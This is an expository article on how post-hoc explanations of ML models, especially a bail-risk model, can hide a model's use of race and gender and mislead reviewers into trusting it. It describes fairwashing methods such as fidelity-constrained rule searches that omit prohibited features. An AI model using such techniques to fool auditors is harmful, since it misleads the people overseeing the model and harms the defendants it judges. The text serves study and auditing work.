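# Misleading explanations that lead people to trust biased models

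## Why reviewers were asked to judge models by their explanations (to 2019)

An explanation of a machine-learning model describes to people how the model makes its predictions. Courts, lenders and hospitals use such models to sort people by risk, often without being able to see how the models work. In the 2010s, a growing number of researchers proposed to solve this problem by having a reviewer read an explanation of the model and decide whether the model deserved trust.

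This remedy can fail when an explanation is misleading, meaning that it leads a reader to a different verdict on the model than seeing the model itself would. A reader might approve a model that uses race, for example, because the explanation mentions only the criminal record. Researchers call it fairwashing when someone chooses an explanation to make an unfair model look fair, but an explanation can also mislead without anyone intending it.

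### A model that advises judges on bail

Police in the United States arrest more than 10 million people a year. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for a trial that may be months away. By law, the judge should release only defendants who seem unlikely to flee or commit another crime, and a model can predict whether they will. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) describes state court records of about 32,000 released defendants. Each record has 37 features, which are facts the model takes as input, such as age, race, gender, the current charge, past arrests, and whether the person pays rent. Each record also labels the defendant "risky" if they fled or committed a new crime and "not risky" otherwise. A learning algorithm looks for patterns that connect features to these outcomes, and the resulting model applies the patterns to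 new defendants.

A judge who receives only the word "risky" is dealing with a black box, a model whose workings the reviewer cannot see or cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to understand, as deep neural networks tend to be, or because it is proprietary. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use widely in bail and parole decisions, is proprietary and needs more than 130 factors to calculate.

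A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour produced after training, separately from the model itself. It may be a surrogate, which is a simple, readable model built to imitate the black box and shown in its place. For bail decisions, this could be half a page of if-then rules. It may also be a feature attribution, which scores each feature's contribution to a prediction. For example, a missed court date might count heavily towards "risky", and owning a house might count slightly against it.

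The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is fidelity, the share of cases in which its predictions match the model's. If the surrogate E and the black box B agree on 980 of 1,000 defendants, fidelity is 98%. Lakkaraju and Bastani write this as 1 − L(E, B), where L is the expected rate of disagreement. Faithfulness, by contrast, is whether the explanation names what the model actually uses. Much of the early literature used the two words interchangeably, which hid the problem, because counting matching predictions doesn't show how the surrogate or the model reached them.

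Reviewers care a great deal about which features a model uses. A prohibited feature is an input that the reviewer thinks the model must not use, such as race. A desired feature is one that the reviewer expects a sound model to use, such as past failures to appear in court. A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a prohibited one, as a postcode does for race where neighbourhoods are segregated.

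Reviewers may have to judge a whole model or a single prediction, and Lakkaraju and Bastani match each task with a kind of explanation. A global explanation summarises the entire model and suits approval before deployment, such as when a court administrator decides whether to adopt the bail model. A local explanation covers a single prediction and suits someone who plans to review every decision, such as a judge considering one defendant at a time. A local explanation can be accurate for one defendant but a poor guide to how the model treats others.

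People may also say they trust a model without relying on it, that is, acting on its output, or rely on it without saying they trust it. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) measured both stated trust and reliance, by asking participants how much they trusted a model and counting how often they changed their own predictions to match the model's. Many studies of explanations measured only stated trust.

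### Wolves, huskies and snow

Explanations can reveal flaws in a model that test accuracy misses. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". It got 94% of held-out posts right, partly by relying on words like "Posting" and "Host" that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages from other sources, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many of these accidental clues reached 69.0% on those pages, although it had scored lower on the original test. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse model, but online workers with no expertise in machine learning could generally pick the better one from explanations shown side by side.

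Those explanations came from LIME, the method the paper introduced. To explain one prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a post, and records what the black box predicts for each. It then fits a short weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to copies that stay close to the original. Formally, it looks for the readable model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the black box f in the neighbourhood defined by π, and Ω grows with the complexity of g. The weights in g are the feature attribution. This procedure optimises fidelity near one case. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested faithfulness on simple models that used at most ten features per case, so they knew which features LIME should find, and it recovered over 90% of them.

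Ribeiro and colleagues ran the experiment that did most to make explanations look like a safeguard. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. It was meant to tell wolves from huskies, but they trained it on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

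The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the model labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which showed only the patches that had driven the prediction, and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or background.

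| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The shift is large for so few people, but the design allows other interpretations. The same students answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group saw the pictures again without explanations. Asking people the same question again can hint that something is wrong. All the students judged a bad model, so the experiment does not show whether explanations improved their judgement or would have lowered their trust in a good model as well.

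Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, later ran the husky task with the missing comparison groups. It was one of three tasks, which had 1,150 online participants in total. They tested six attribution methods, but not LIME, and asked people to predict the model's answers on new pictures rather than say whether they trusted it. By the last of three sessions, people who had trained without explanations predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 61.4% for those shown an uninformative heat map and 84.1% for those shown the best method's maps. So explanations did help people find a flaw like snow. In another task, where participants had to work out why a strong model failed on everyday photographs, none of the six methods helped overall compared with no explanation.

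Ribeiro's team also did not test explanations chosen to persuade, which matter more for a bail model. They had rigged the classifier, but LIME highlighted snow because snow moved the prediction, and any student could see that snow is not part of a wolf. A company that wants a court to adopt its model has a reason to prefer one explanation over another, and it can choose one that cites proxies. The husky result is weak evidence of how well readers would judge a model in that situation.

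### Early doubts

In the same year, Lipton (2016) warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people who tune explanations to satisfy their audience might, deliberately or not, end up with "misleading but plausible explanations". He compared them to employers and universities, which credit their choices to virtues such as leadership or originality. Journalists and social scientists have shown that these reasons often disguise racial or gender discrimination. Lipton also noted that nobody had settled how an explanation given under the European Union's proposed right to an explanation could be "proven correct and not merely appeasing".

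*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017), a short position paper, describes how explanations could become misleading without bad intent. Researchers compare explanation methods by asking people which ones they understand and trust, and people favour explanations that match their expectations. Past a certain point, explanations are rated higher for fitting what readers already believe, even as they become less faithful to the model. Researchers publish and imitate the methods that rate well, so the drift accumulates. Herman called explanations "persuasive" if they give up fidelity to suit the reader and "descriptive" if they keep as much fidelity as their form allows. The paper reports no experiment, but *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports a relevant one. Participants used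 an image classifier and could see how often it was right, but they still significantly underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human.

Rudin's objection is more fundamental, because it would hold even for a reader with no biases. A post-hoc explanation is a second model, and if it matched the black box everywhere, the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong in the remaining cases. Higher fidelity does not solve the problem, since an explanation whose predictions are almost identical to the black box's might use completely different features.

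Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both were correlated with race in the data she had seen, so a fairly accurate surrogate could give a person's being black as the reason for a predicted arrest, even though the model does not use race as an input. Rudin thinks this happened to COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race to the COMPAS scores and alleged that COMPAS itself depended on race. In her view, COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlations with age and criminal history. Here the explanation makes the model look worse than it is. Because of the same correlations, a model that does use race could be explained by age and criminal history alone.

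Rudin concluded that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough to read, and cited a three-rule model that predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS using only age and the number of past crimes. Ribeiro and colleagues, however, held that readable models are less flexible, accurate or efficient in some domains, including text, and Lakkaraju and Bastani held that complex models typically perform better. Rudin called this supposed trade-off a myth for records with meaningful features, such as those courts have. If she is right, a bail judge doesn't need a surrogate. But a company can hardly charge for each use of a three-rule model, and as long as vendors sell black boxes, reviewers will have to make do with explanations.

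### Reasons with nothing in them

A separate worry from social psychology was that people may respond to the presence of a reason and pay little attention to its content. The evidence usually cited is *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first, giving no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person and big if the experimenter had more.

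| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

People who retell the study often leave out the bottom row, where the empty reason had no effect. The groups had only 15 to 25 people each, and one of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis. A statistical critique, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), pools both rows and gets 37.5% agreement without a reason and 50% with an empty one. The standard error of that 12.5-point difference is 11 points. Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the effect and found that the content of the reason mattered, since fewer people gave way to "I don't want to wait" than to "I feel really sick". Langer's group answered that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which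 is a much weaker claim than the popular one.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to software. Thirty people with an IT background, ten per group, used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. For lunch the app recommended salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four of ten did with empty explanations and four of ten with real ones. The median response to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones, though on most other trust questions the empty and real explanations drew the same median. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small. The comparison is also flawed because the empty text included a promise that the recommended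 meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and some participants gave that promise as their reason for choosing the salad.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 189 people tried to choose the best ages at which to claim US Social Security benefits. After practice with useful explanations, they missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after empty explanations and 2.87 after none. Yet the two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the software agent that provided them, which shows that readers' satisfaction is a poor test of an explanation. The experiment does not support the idea that any explanation will satisfy people, however, because those given empty ones were no more satisfied with the practice session than those given none.

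The studies of empty reasons are an imperfect guide to bail models, because an explanation that lists missed court dates and prior jail terms has plenty of content. A law-trained reader may study it closely, find that it names the factors a sound model should use, and approve the model. Whether close reading protects the reader depends on an assumption that Lakkaraju and Bastani identified behind existing methods, that a high-fidelity explanation will reveal the black box's biases. They proved that even perfect fidelity does not guarantee this, then tested on law students what happens when the assumption fails.

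## How an accurate summary can omit what a model uses (2019)

A surrogate can omit race and still closely match a model that uses it, because the surrogate can rely on proxies such as postcode. Lakkaraju and Bastani build on this observation to define a misleading explanation and give a condition under which one must exist, even for a reader who demands high fidelity.

### What counts as misleading

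The theory treats an explanation E as a small model in its own right, which takes a defendant's record x and predicts a label, just as the black box B does. Its error is

L(E, B) = 𝔼[ℓ(E(x), B(x))],

where ℓ is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match, and 𝔼 is the average over the population of defendants. L is therefore the rate of disagreement, and fidelity is 1 − L. The true outcome appears nowhere in the formula, so an explanation can have perfect fidelity to a model that is usually wrong. The average also belongs to one population, and an explanation that matches the model on one state's defendants may match it less well on another's.

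O(E) is 1 if a reader who sees the explanation E trusts the black box B, and 0 otherwise. O*(B) is 1 if B deserves that trust, and 0 otherwise. An explanation is misleading if O(E) ≠ O*(B).

Under this definition, an explanation can mislead without anyone intending it to, and it can make people trust a bad model or distrust a good one. If a bail model uses gender, a list of rules that omits gender misleads a reviewer who thinks bail decisions must ignore it, but perhaps not one who has no objection to its use. The theory's weakness is that O* assumes there is a correct verdict, even though people disagree about what a model may use. Lakkaraju and Bastani took the correct verdict from people who could see the model's own rules.

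For their proofs, Lakkaraju and Bastani needed a simple account of how readers decide whether to trust a model. In it, each feature is desired, prohibited, or one the reader doesn't mind either way. An explanation is acceptable if the desired features appear in it and the prohibited ones do not. The reader trusts the model B if its explanation E is acceptable and the rate at which the two disagree, L(E, B), is at most ε₊, the highest rate the reader will tolerate. For a reader who demands 95% fidelity, ε₊ is 0.05. When the same reader sees the model itself, only the feature test applies. If the reader would accept the explanation but reject the model, Lakkaraju and Bastani call the explanation "potentially misleading", with "potentially" added because only real readers can show whether it misleads anyone.

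This imagined reader is crude, checking only whether a feature appears and not how the rule uses it. A list would pass even if missed court dates lowered a defendant's predicted risk, or affected only a handful of people. A careful lawyer might do better. But the imagined reader knows the true fidelity, while a real one usually has to take that number from whoever supplies the explanation. The assumption held up reasonably well as a first approximation, since the law students who later judged the bail model mostly gave race and gender as their reasons.

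### Two features that always agree

The first theorem states that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be potentially misleading. One example is enough to prove it.

Suppose each person has two features, a desired one, x₁, and a prohibited one, x₂. x₁ is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and x₂ always equals x₁. The outcome to predict is 1 if x₂ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The black box checks whether x₂ ≥ 0, so it is never wrong. The explanation checks whether x₁ ≥ 0. Of the three people below, only the first two could exist in this population.

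| x₁ (desired) | x₂ (prohibited) | Black box | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 1 |

Since x₁ and x₂ never differ, L(E, B) = 0. The assumed reader would reject the black box if they knew it used x₂, but would accept it after reading the explanation, which mentions only x₁.

More test data would not reveal the difference, because the model and the explanation agree wherever data exist. They disagree on the third row, but discovering this requires making up that record and submitting it to the black box, which a reviewer who has only the explanation cannot do.

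Real features rarely match perfectly, and the example proves only that such a case is possible. For practical purposes the second theorem matters more.

### Features that only roughly agree

The second theorem concerns how closely an acceptable explanation can match a black box B that the reader would reject. The proof uses a substitute, B₊, which is the acceptable model closest to B. B₊ can be arbitrarily complex but cannot use the prohibited features. The reader is shown E₊, the best acceptable explanation of B₊. Four quantities then determine how close the match to B can be.

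| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L(E, B) | How often the best readable explanation disagrees with the black box when it may mention anything, including race | 0.02 |
| ε_R = L(B₊, B) | How often the substitute disagrees with the black box | 0.01 |
| ε_A = L(E₊, B₊) − L(E′, B₊) | The extra disagreement with the substitute that comes from insisting on an acceptable explanation; E′ is the best readable explanation of B₊ without that restriction | 0.005 |
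| ε₊ | The most disagreement the reader will tolerate | 0.05 |

Lakkaraju and Bastani print the difference for ε_A with its terms reversed, which would make ε_A zero or negative. The table uses the order their argument requires.

The proof relies on the triangle inequality, L(F, H) ≤ L(F, G) + L(G, H) for any three models. If F and H give a defendant different labels, G cannot match both of them, so every disagreement on the left also turns up at least once on the right. Applied to the models in the table, this gives

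L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E₊, B₊) + ε_R
= L(E′, B₊) + ε_A + ε_R
≤ L(E, B₊) + ε_A + ε_R
≤ L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A.

The first line goes from the explanation to the black box through the substitute. The second rewrites the explanation's error using the definition of ε_A. The third holds because E′ is the best readable explanation of the substitute, so E cannot be a better one. The last goes from E to the substitute through the black box, which adds ε_R a second time.

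If L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊, then E₊ is potentially misleading. With the example values, the sum is 0.02 + 2(0.01) + 0.005 = 0.045, so there is an explanation that omits race and has at least 95.5% fidelity, which is enough for a reader who requires 95%. If ε_R were 0.02, the sum would be 0.065, and the theorem would not guarantee 95% fidelity. The explanation might still reach 95%, because the inequality gives only the worst case.

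Lakkaraju and Bastani expected ε_A to be small, because a model that doesn't use race should have a good explanation that doesn't mention it. That leaves ε_R, which is small when proxies carry enough information to reconstruct the prohibited features. Such information is common. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) predicted people's sex or race from the other features better than chance in all four of their data sets, which covered income, law students, intensive-care patients and recidivism.

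ε_R can also be small without any proxies. Suppose race decides the label for one defendant in a hundred and other features decide the rest. A model that ignores race can then match the black box on about 99% of defendants. In the bail records, the other 1% would be some 320 people whose label depended on their race. Fidelity close to 100% means that such people are few, but a reviewer who objects to any use of race would still want to know about them.

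### A search for acceptable rules

The theorem guarantees only that an explanation exists. To find one for a real model, Lakkaraju and Bastani extended MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), a method that Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) had introduced in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*.

MUSE uses two levels of if-then rules to describe a black-box model. An outer rule picks out a group, such as defendants charged with a felony. Inner rules describe how the model labels people in that group, for instance as "risky" if they have missed a court date and have a prior arrest. The search favors lists of rules that seldom disagree with the model. To keep the lists easy to follow, it also favors few conditions and exactly one rule for as many people as possible, and it caps the number of rules.

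The method was meant to let readers choose which features appear in the outer rules, so that a doctor could ask how a depression model treats patients with different exercise and smoking habits. The 2020 extension kept all of the rewards but let someone who wants approval choose the features. It excluded any rule that mentioned a prohibited feature and added a reward for each desired feature that appeared.

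Because fidelity is still a goal of the search, the resulting rules mostly describe the model's decisions accurately. For the bail model, the search found a list without race or gender that matched more than 98% of decisions on defendants whose records were not used to build the list. Such a close match was not guaranteed, because finding the best list exactly is computationally hard and MUSE's approximate search guarantees only about a fifth of the best possible score. The match is an empirical result for these records and this model, and it fits what the second theorem would lead us to expect.

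### Fairwashing

A year before the bail study appeared, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) examined the same danger in terms of outcomes and coined the term "fairwashing" in their paper *Fairwashing*. They described a company that fears an audit, or that faces a "suing group" of people who demand to know why the model turned them down. Since European law did not say what makes an explanation valid, the company could look for a surrogate that imitates its model well but treats people more fairly, then present the surrogate as the explanation. They called this step rationalisation.

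"More fairly" needs a measure. They used demographic parity, under which a model is fair if it gives the favourable label to the same share of each group. Unfairness is the gap between the two shares:

|P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)|,

where ŷ is the predicted label and s marks the group. If a model predicts a high income for 30% of men and 17% of women, its unfairness is 0.13.

The researchers trained black boxes on two public data sets. The first had 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, used to predict who earned more than $50,000. The second had 6,167 records of Florida offenders, collected by ProPublica and used to predict who would reoffend within two years. The researchers then generated many short rule lists with different trade-offs between fidelity and fairness. From the lists that were at most half as unfair as the black box, they chose the one with the highest fidelity.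 They also used an auditing tool to rank how much each feature mattered in the black box and in the chosen list.

| | Census income (gender) | Florida reoffending (race) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness of the black box | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the surrogate | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the surrogate | 0.908 | 0.748 |
| Rank of gender or race in the black box | 2nd | 5th |
| Rank of gender or race in the surrogate | last | 13th |

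A reader who required 95% fidelity would have rejected both surrogates. The Florida surrogate's label differs from the model's for a quarter of the people it is supposed to explain, which is too many for an accurate summary. At that point the paper had shown that fairwashing was possible, but with a loss of fidelity that an attentive auditor might notice.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, weakened that reassurance. It tested other kinds of surrogate on four data sets, again requiring each surrogate to be at most half as unfair as the black box. Fidelity stayed above 92% for census income, 96% for a bank's marketing calls, 90% for credit-card defaults and 81% for the Florida records. Surrogates built without any fairness requirement were not much more faithful, so an auditor who compared the two would have noticed little wrong. The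 credit-card result is weaker evidence than it seems, because those black boxes had little unfairness to hide. Their demographic parity gaps were only 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.24 to 0.28 for the Florida models.

Testing a tailored explanation on people it was not made for may not expose it. Aïvodji and colleagues found similar fidelity and unfairness when they evaluated their surrogates on a fresh test set. They also compared surrogates with models other than the ones they had been built to explain. On the census data, a surrogate with 95% fidelity to a neural network had 93% to 95% fidelity to three models of different types. Because it matched all four models almost equally well, readers can learn little from it about how any one of them works.

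They suggested a different check: calculating how fair and how unfair a surrogate can be at a given fidelity. If the range is wide, whoever picks the explanation can make the model appear more or less fair. The range was wider for the census income data than for the Florida records.

Other researchers altered the model instead of the explanation, so that standard methods such as LIME would score a discriminatory feature as unimportant. However, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a check that scored correct explanations above the manipulated ones.

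### Hidden use and unequal outcomes

Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanation leaves out a feature that the model uses, while the fairwashed surrogates understate how differently the model treats two groups. An explanation can omit a feature and still have high fidelity, but high fidelity limits how much a surrogate can understate the difference between groups. Simple arithmetic gives that limit.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 500 are Black and 500 are white. A model uses race and labels 250 of the Black defendants and 150 of the white ones as risky. A summary of the model that omits race gives the same label for 980 of the defendants. The other 20 are all Black defendants whom the model labels as risky and the summary does not.

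| | Black defendants labelled risky | White defendants labelled risky | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 250 of 500 (50%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 20 points |
| Summary | 230 of 500 (46%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 16 points |

The summary has 98% fidelity but never mentions race, so readers can't see that the model uses it. Anyone who applies the summary's rules to the records will still find four fifths of the model's gap between the two groups. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that, in general, a summary's gap differs from the model's by exactly the difference between the two groups' average errors, where an error is the summary's label minus the model's. Here the average error is −20/500 for Black defendants and 0 for white defendants, so the gaps differ by 4 percentage points.

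The protection is weaker for small groups. If only 100 of the 1,000 defendants are Black, and the model labels 50 of them risky and 270 of the 900 white defendants risky, the gap is again 20 points. The same 20 disagreements now reduce the number of Black defendants labeled risky to 30, which eliminates the gap while overall fidelity stays at 98%. A disagreement rate of L can shift the gap by at most L divided by the smaller group's share of the population. Fidelity among the Black defendants would be 80%, so an auditor who checked each group separately would notice.

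Measuring fidelity separately for each group can also fail, because it ignores the direction of the errors. In the earlier example with two groups of 500, suppose the summary clears ten Black defendants whom the model classifies as risky and flags ten white defendants whom the model does not. Fidelity is 98% in both groups, but the summary shows a gap of 16 points instead of the model's 20.

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposed a detector that takes into account the direction of the surrogate's disagreements with the model. For each group, it measures how often the surrogate repeats the model's positive labels and how often it turns a negative label into a positive one, then compares the results across groups. For one model of the Florida records, halving the surrogate's gap made the difference between groups on this measure about four times as large.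 How well the detector works depends on the threshold the auditor sets. With a lenient threshold, a surrogate with no gap could go undetected when the model's gap was 0.214. A stricter threshold forced the surrogate's gap up to at least 0.107, still only half the model's.

Shamsabadi and colleagues also proved that an auditor can't expect the understatement to disappear. Suppose a surrogate repeats 95% of the model's "risky" labels and wrongly adds the label to 2% of everyone else, at the same rates in both groups. If the model's gap between the groups is 20 points, the surrogate's gap is (0.95 − 0.02) × 20, or 18.6 points. Errors made at equal rates in both groups still make an unfair model look slightly fairer, so a smaller gap in the explanation doesn't prove bad faith.

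Errors can also fall unevenly across groups when nobody intends to mislead. When Balagopalan's team built ordinary surrogates, fidelity for one racial group in the law-student data was as much as 13.5 points below the average. On the recidivism records the shortfall was never more than 0.9 points, so accidental distortion is less of a concern for data like the bail judge's.

None of these checks reveals whether a model uses race. In the first theorem's example, the model and the explanation agree on everyone, so there are no errors to compare. Everyone with x₂ at or above zero gets one label and everyone below zero gets the other. This is the largest inequality possible, and the explanation reproduces it exactly. A reviewer who counted outcomes would find the inequality but still not know whether x₁ or x₂ had caused it. Similarly, a 20-point gap in bail decisions could come from a model that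 uses race or, as in Rudin's reading of COMPAS, from one that does not. Telling them apart requires access to the model, because someone has to change only the race on a defendant's record and see whether the output changes.

A model's hidden use of race can matter even when a summary without race makes nearly the same decisions. A court that approves the black box because of the summary also accepts the black box's decisions about the defendants on whom the two disagree. If the court later uses the model in a county where postcode and race are less closely linked, the summary may stop matching it. If the summary is accurate enough, the court could use it in place of the black box. Nobody's label would then depend directly on race, although most of the gap would remain.

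### When there is only one decision to explain

A person who contests a refusal usually has only that one decision, so they can't check for bias by counting outcomes. An explanation of the refusal has to match only one prediction, so its fidelity means very little. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on 2,634 women in the census data whom the model had turned down and whose closest neighbours in the data it treated unequally by gender. For each woman, they found a rule list that matched the model's decision about her and showed no gender gap among those neighbours.

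An explanation of one decision can be true and still mislead. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that tell people what change to their record would have changed the decision. In its fictional example, a lender tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it had she been a man. The lender does not tell her that, although he has said that he prefers explanations that change as few features as possible.

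Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not rank first under the criterion the provider was supposed to follow. Alice's lender broke his own rule, but a shrewder one could look at the candidate explanations before choosing which rule to announce. In another of their loan examples, an explanation that changes gender ranks first when the criterion is the number of changed features, but one that leaves gender alone ranks first when it is the size of the changes. Both criteria are standard. When they tested whether an auditor could detect cherry-picking, it often affected the usual quality measures less than ordinary variation between valid explanations did. Even an auditor with full access to the procedure could struggle to tell a cherry-picked explanation from an honest one.

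## The bail study: law students and a model that used race and gender (2020)

The theorems show that an explanation can omit race and still match a model that uses it, but they assume a reader who checks only which features appear. To find out how real readers react, Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students. Sixteen said they had in-depth knowledge of how judges decide bail, and the other 31 said they had at least some familiarity. The paper calls the students domain experts based on these self-descriptions.

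### The model and its explanations

The students first went through all 37 features in the bail records and marked which were relevant to predicting whether a defendant is risky and which a model should leave out. They voted to exclude race and gender far more often than any other feature. The features they most wanted a model to use were past jail terms and past failures to appear in court.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that the students should dislike, because it used race and gender and ignored both of the desired features. They built it with MUSE, the search for rule lists described above, but fitted the rules to what defendants had actually done rather than to another model's predictions. The "black box" was therefore a short list of readable rules, so some of the students could judge it directly. It was right about 83.28% of the defendants in a test set containing a quarter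 of the records. The paper does not report how many defendants were risky, so readers can't tell whether this is more accurate than calling everyone "not risky".

The model's rules are crude and differ by race. For defendants who are not African American, they are based on the criminal record. For example, the model classifies someone with no prior convictions as not risky. None of the rules for African American defendants takes past crimes into account. Under these rules, a man who does not pay rent is risky, and so is anyone who has not been to college and does not live with a partner. Earning at least $70,000 counts in a defendant's favour, as does being at least 35 and having children.

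Lakkaraju and Bastani used the same search to produce three explanations of this model, which they called E1, E2 and E3.

| Item | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% |
| E1 | No | No | 97.3% |
| E2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% |
| E3 | No | Yes | 98.2% |

E3 resembles rules a cautious judge might write. It sorts defendants by their current charge and number of past arrests. It classes those charged with a felony as risky if they have missed a court date and have at least one prior arrest. It classes those charged with a misdemeanour who have several past arrests as risky if they have been in jail.

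A made-up defendant shows how E3 hides the effect of race on the model's labels. He is 25, has no children and no criminal record, earns little, does not pay rent, and faces a misdemeanour charge. The model labels him not risky if he is white, because he has no prior convictions, but risky if he is African American, because he is a man who does not pay rent. E3 labels him not risky in both cases.

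### One question and four answers

Forty-one of the 47 students took the main survey online, with no time limit. Each saw one randomly chosen item from the table, along with its fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani had told them beforehand that the explanations were correlational, not causal. The survey described the item as an explanation "generated by state-of-the-art ML" for a black box that would help judges make bail decisions. The students answered yes or no to the question "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?" and wrote down their reasons.

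The four items cover every combination of the two kinds of feature, so the share of students who answered yes fits in a square.

| | Race and gender visible | Race and gender absent |
|---|---|---|
| Jail terms and missed court dates absent | 9.1% (the model) | 70% (E1) |
| Jail terms and missed court dates visible | 10% (E2) | 88% (E3) |

Almost no students trusted the model when its explanation mentioned race and gender, but most did when the explanation left them out. Lakkaraju and Bastani report that, based on the students' written reasons, trust seemed to depend mainly on whether race and gender appeared, though they do not say how many students gave that reason.

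The results for E2 suggest that students who saw the model itself rejected it because it used race, and not just because it ignored missed court dates. E2 included missed court dates and did no better. It also had the highest fidelity of the three explanations and was the only one that disclosed the use of race. A company that chose among the explanations by how much reviewers liked them would have discarded E2 first.

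### What 41 answers can support

Lakkaraju and Bastani give percentages but not the number of students who saw each item. The groups must have averaged about ten. A rate of 9.1% fits one student in 11. They also report that students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing E3 as after seeing the model itself, which fits eight of nine against one of 11. The counts below are inferred this way. The intervals and significance tests below were calculated from those counts and do not appear in the paper.

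| Item | Reported rate | Inferred count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% | 1 of 11 | 2–38% |
| E2 | 10% | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| E1 | 70% | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| E3 | 88% | 8 of 9 | 57–98% |

These counts add up to 40 students, not 41. No whole-number counts totaling 41 produce all four percentages, so either one student is missing from the results or one of the percentages is slightly wrong. The main finding holds either way. If the missing student saw E3 and answered no, the count for E3 would be 8 of 10, still far above 1 of 11.

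The difference between E3 and the model is very unlikely to be due to chance. If both groups had been equally inclined to say yes, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand experiments (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.001). Comparing E3 with E2 is a fairer test, because both are explanations that mention the desired features, and it gives about the same p-value.

The size of the effect is much less certain, because the figure of 9.8 depends on a single student who trusted the model after seeing its rules. If two had, the figure would have been 4.9.

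The data also can't show that mentioning the desired features made any difference. Lakkaraju and Bastani note that students trusted the model more often after E3 (eight of nine) than after E1 (seven of ten), and suggest that this was because E3 mentioned past jail terms and missed court dates. But a difference this small could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.6), and a study would need about 70 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Leaving out race and gender was enough to get most students to trust the model, but whether mentioning the desired features persuades more of them is an open question.

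Another weakness is that the study used only one example of each kind of explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani argue that because the three had similar fidelity, differences in trust must come from their structure. But rule lists can differ in length and in how sensible each rule sounds, as well as in whether they mention race. The paper prints only the model and E3, so readers can't compare all three explanations. The students' reasons make race and gender the most likely cause, but testing several versions of each explanation would have made a stronger case.

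### What a careful reader could have noticed

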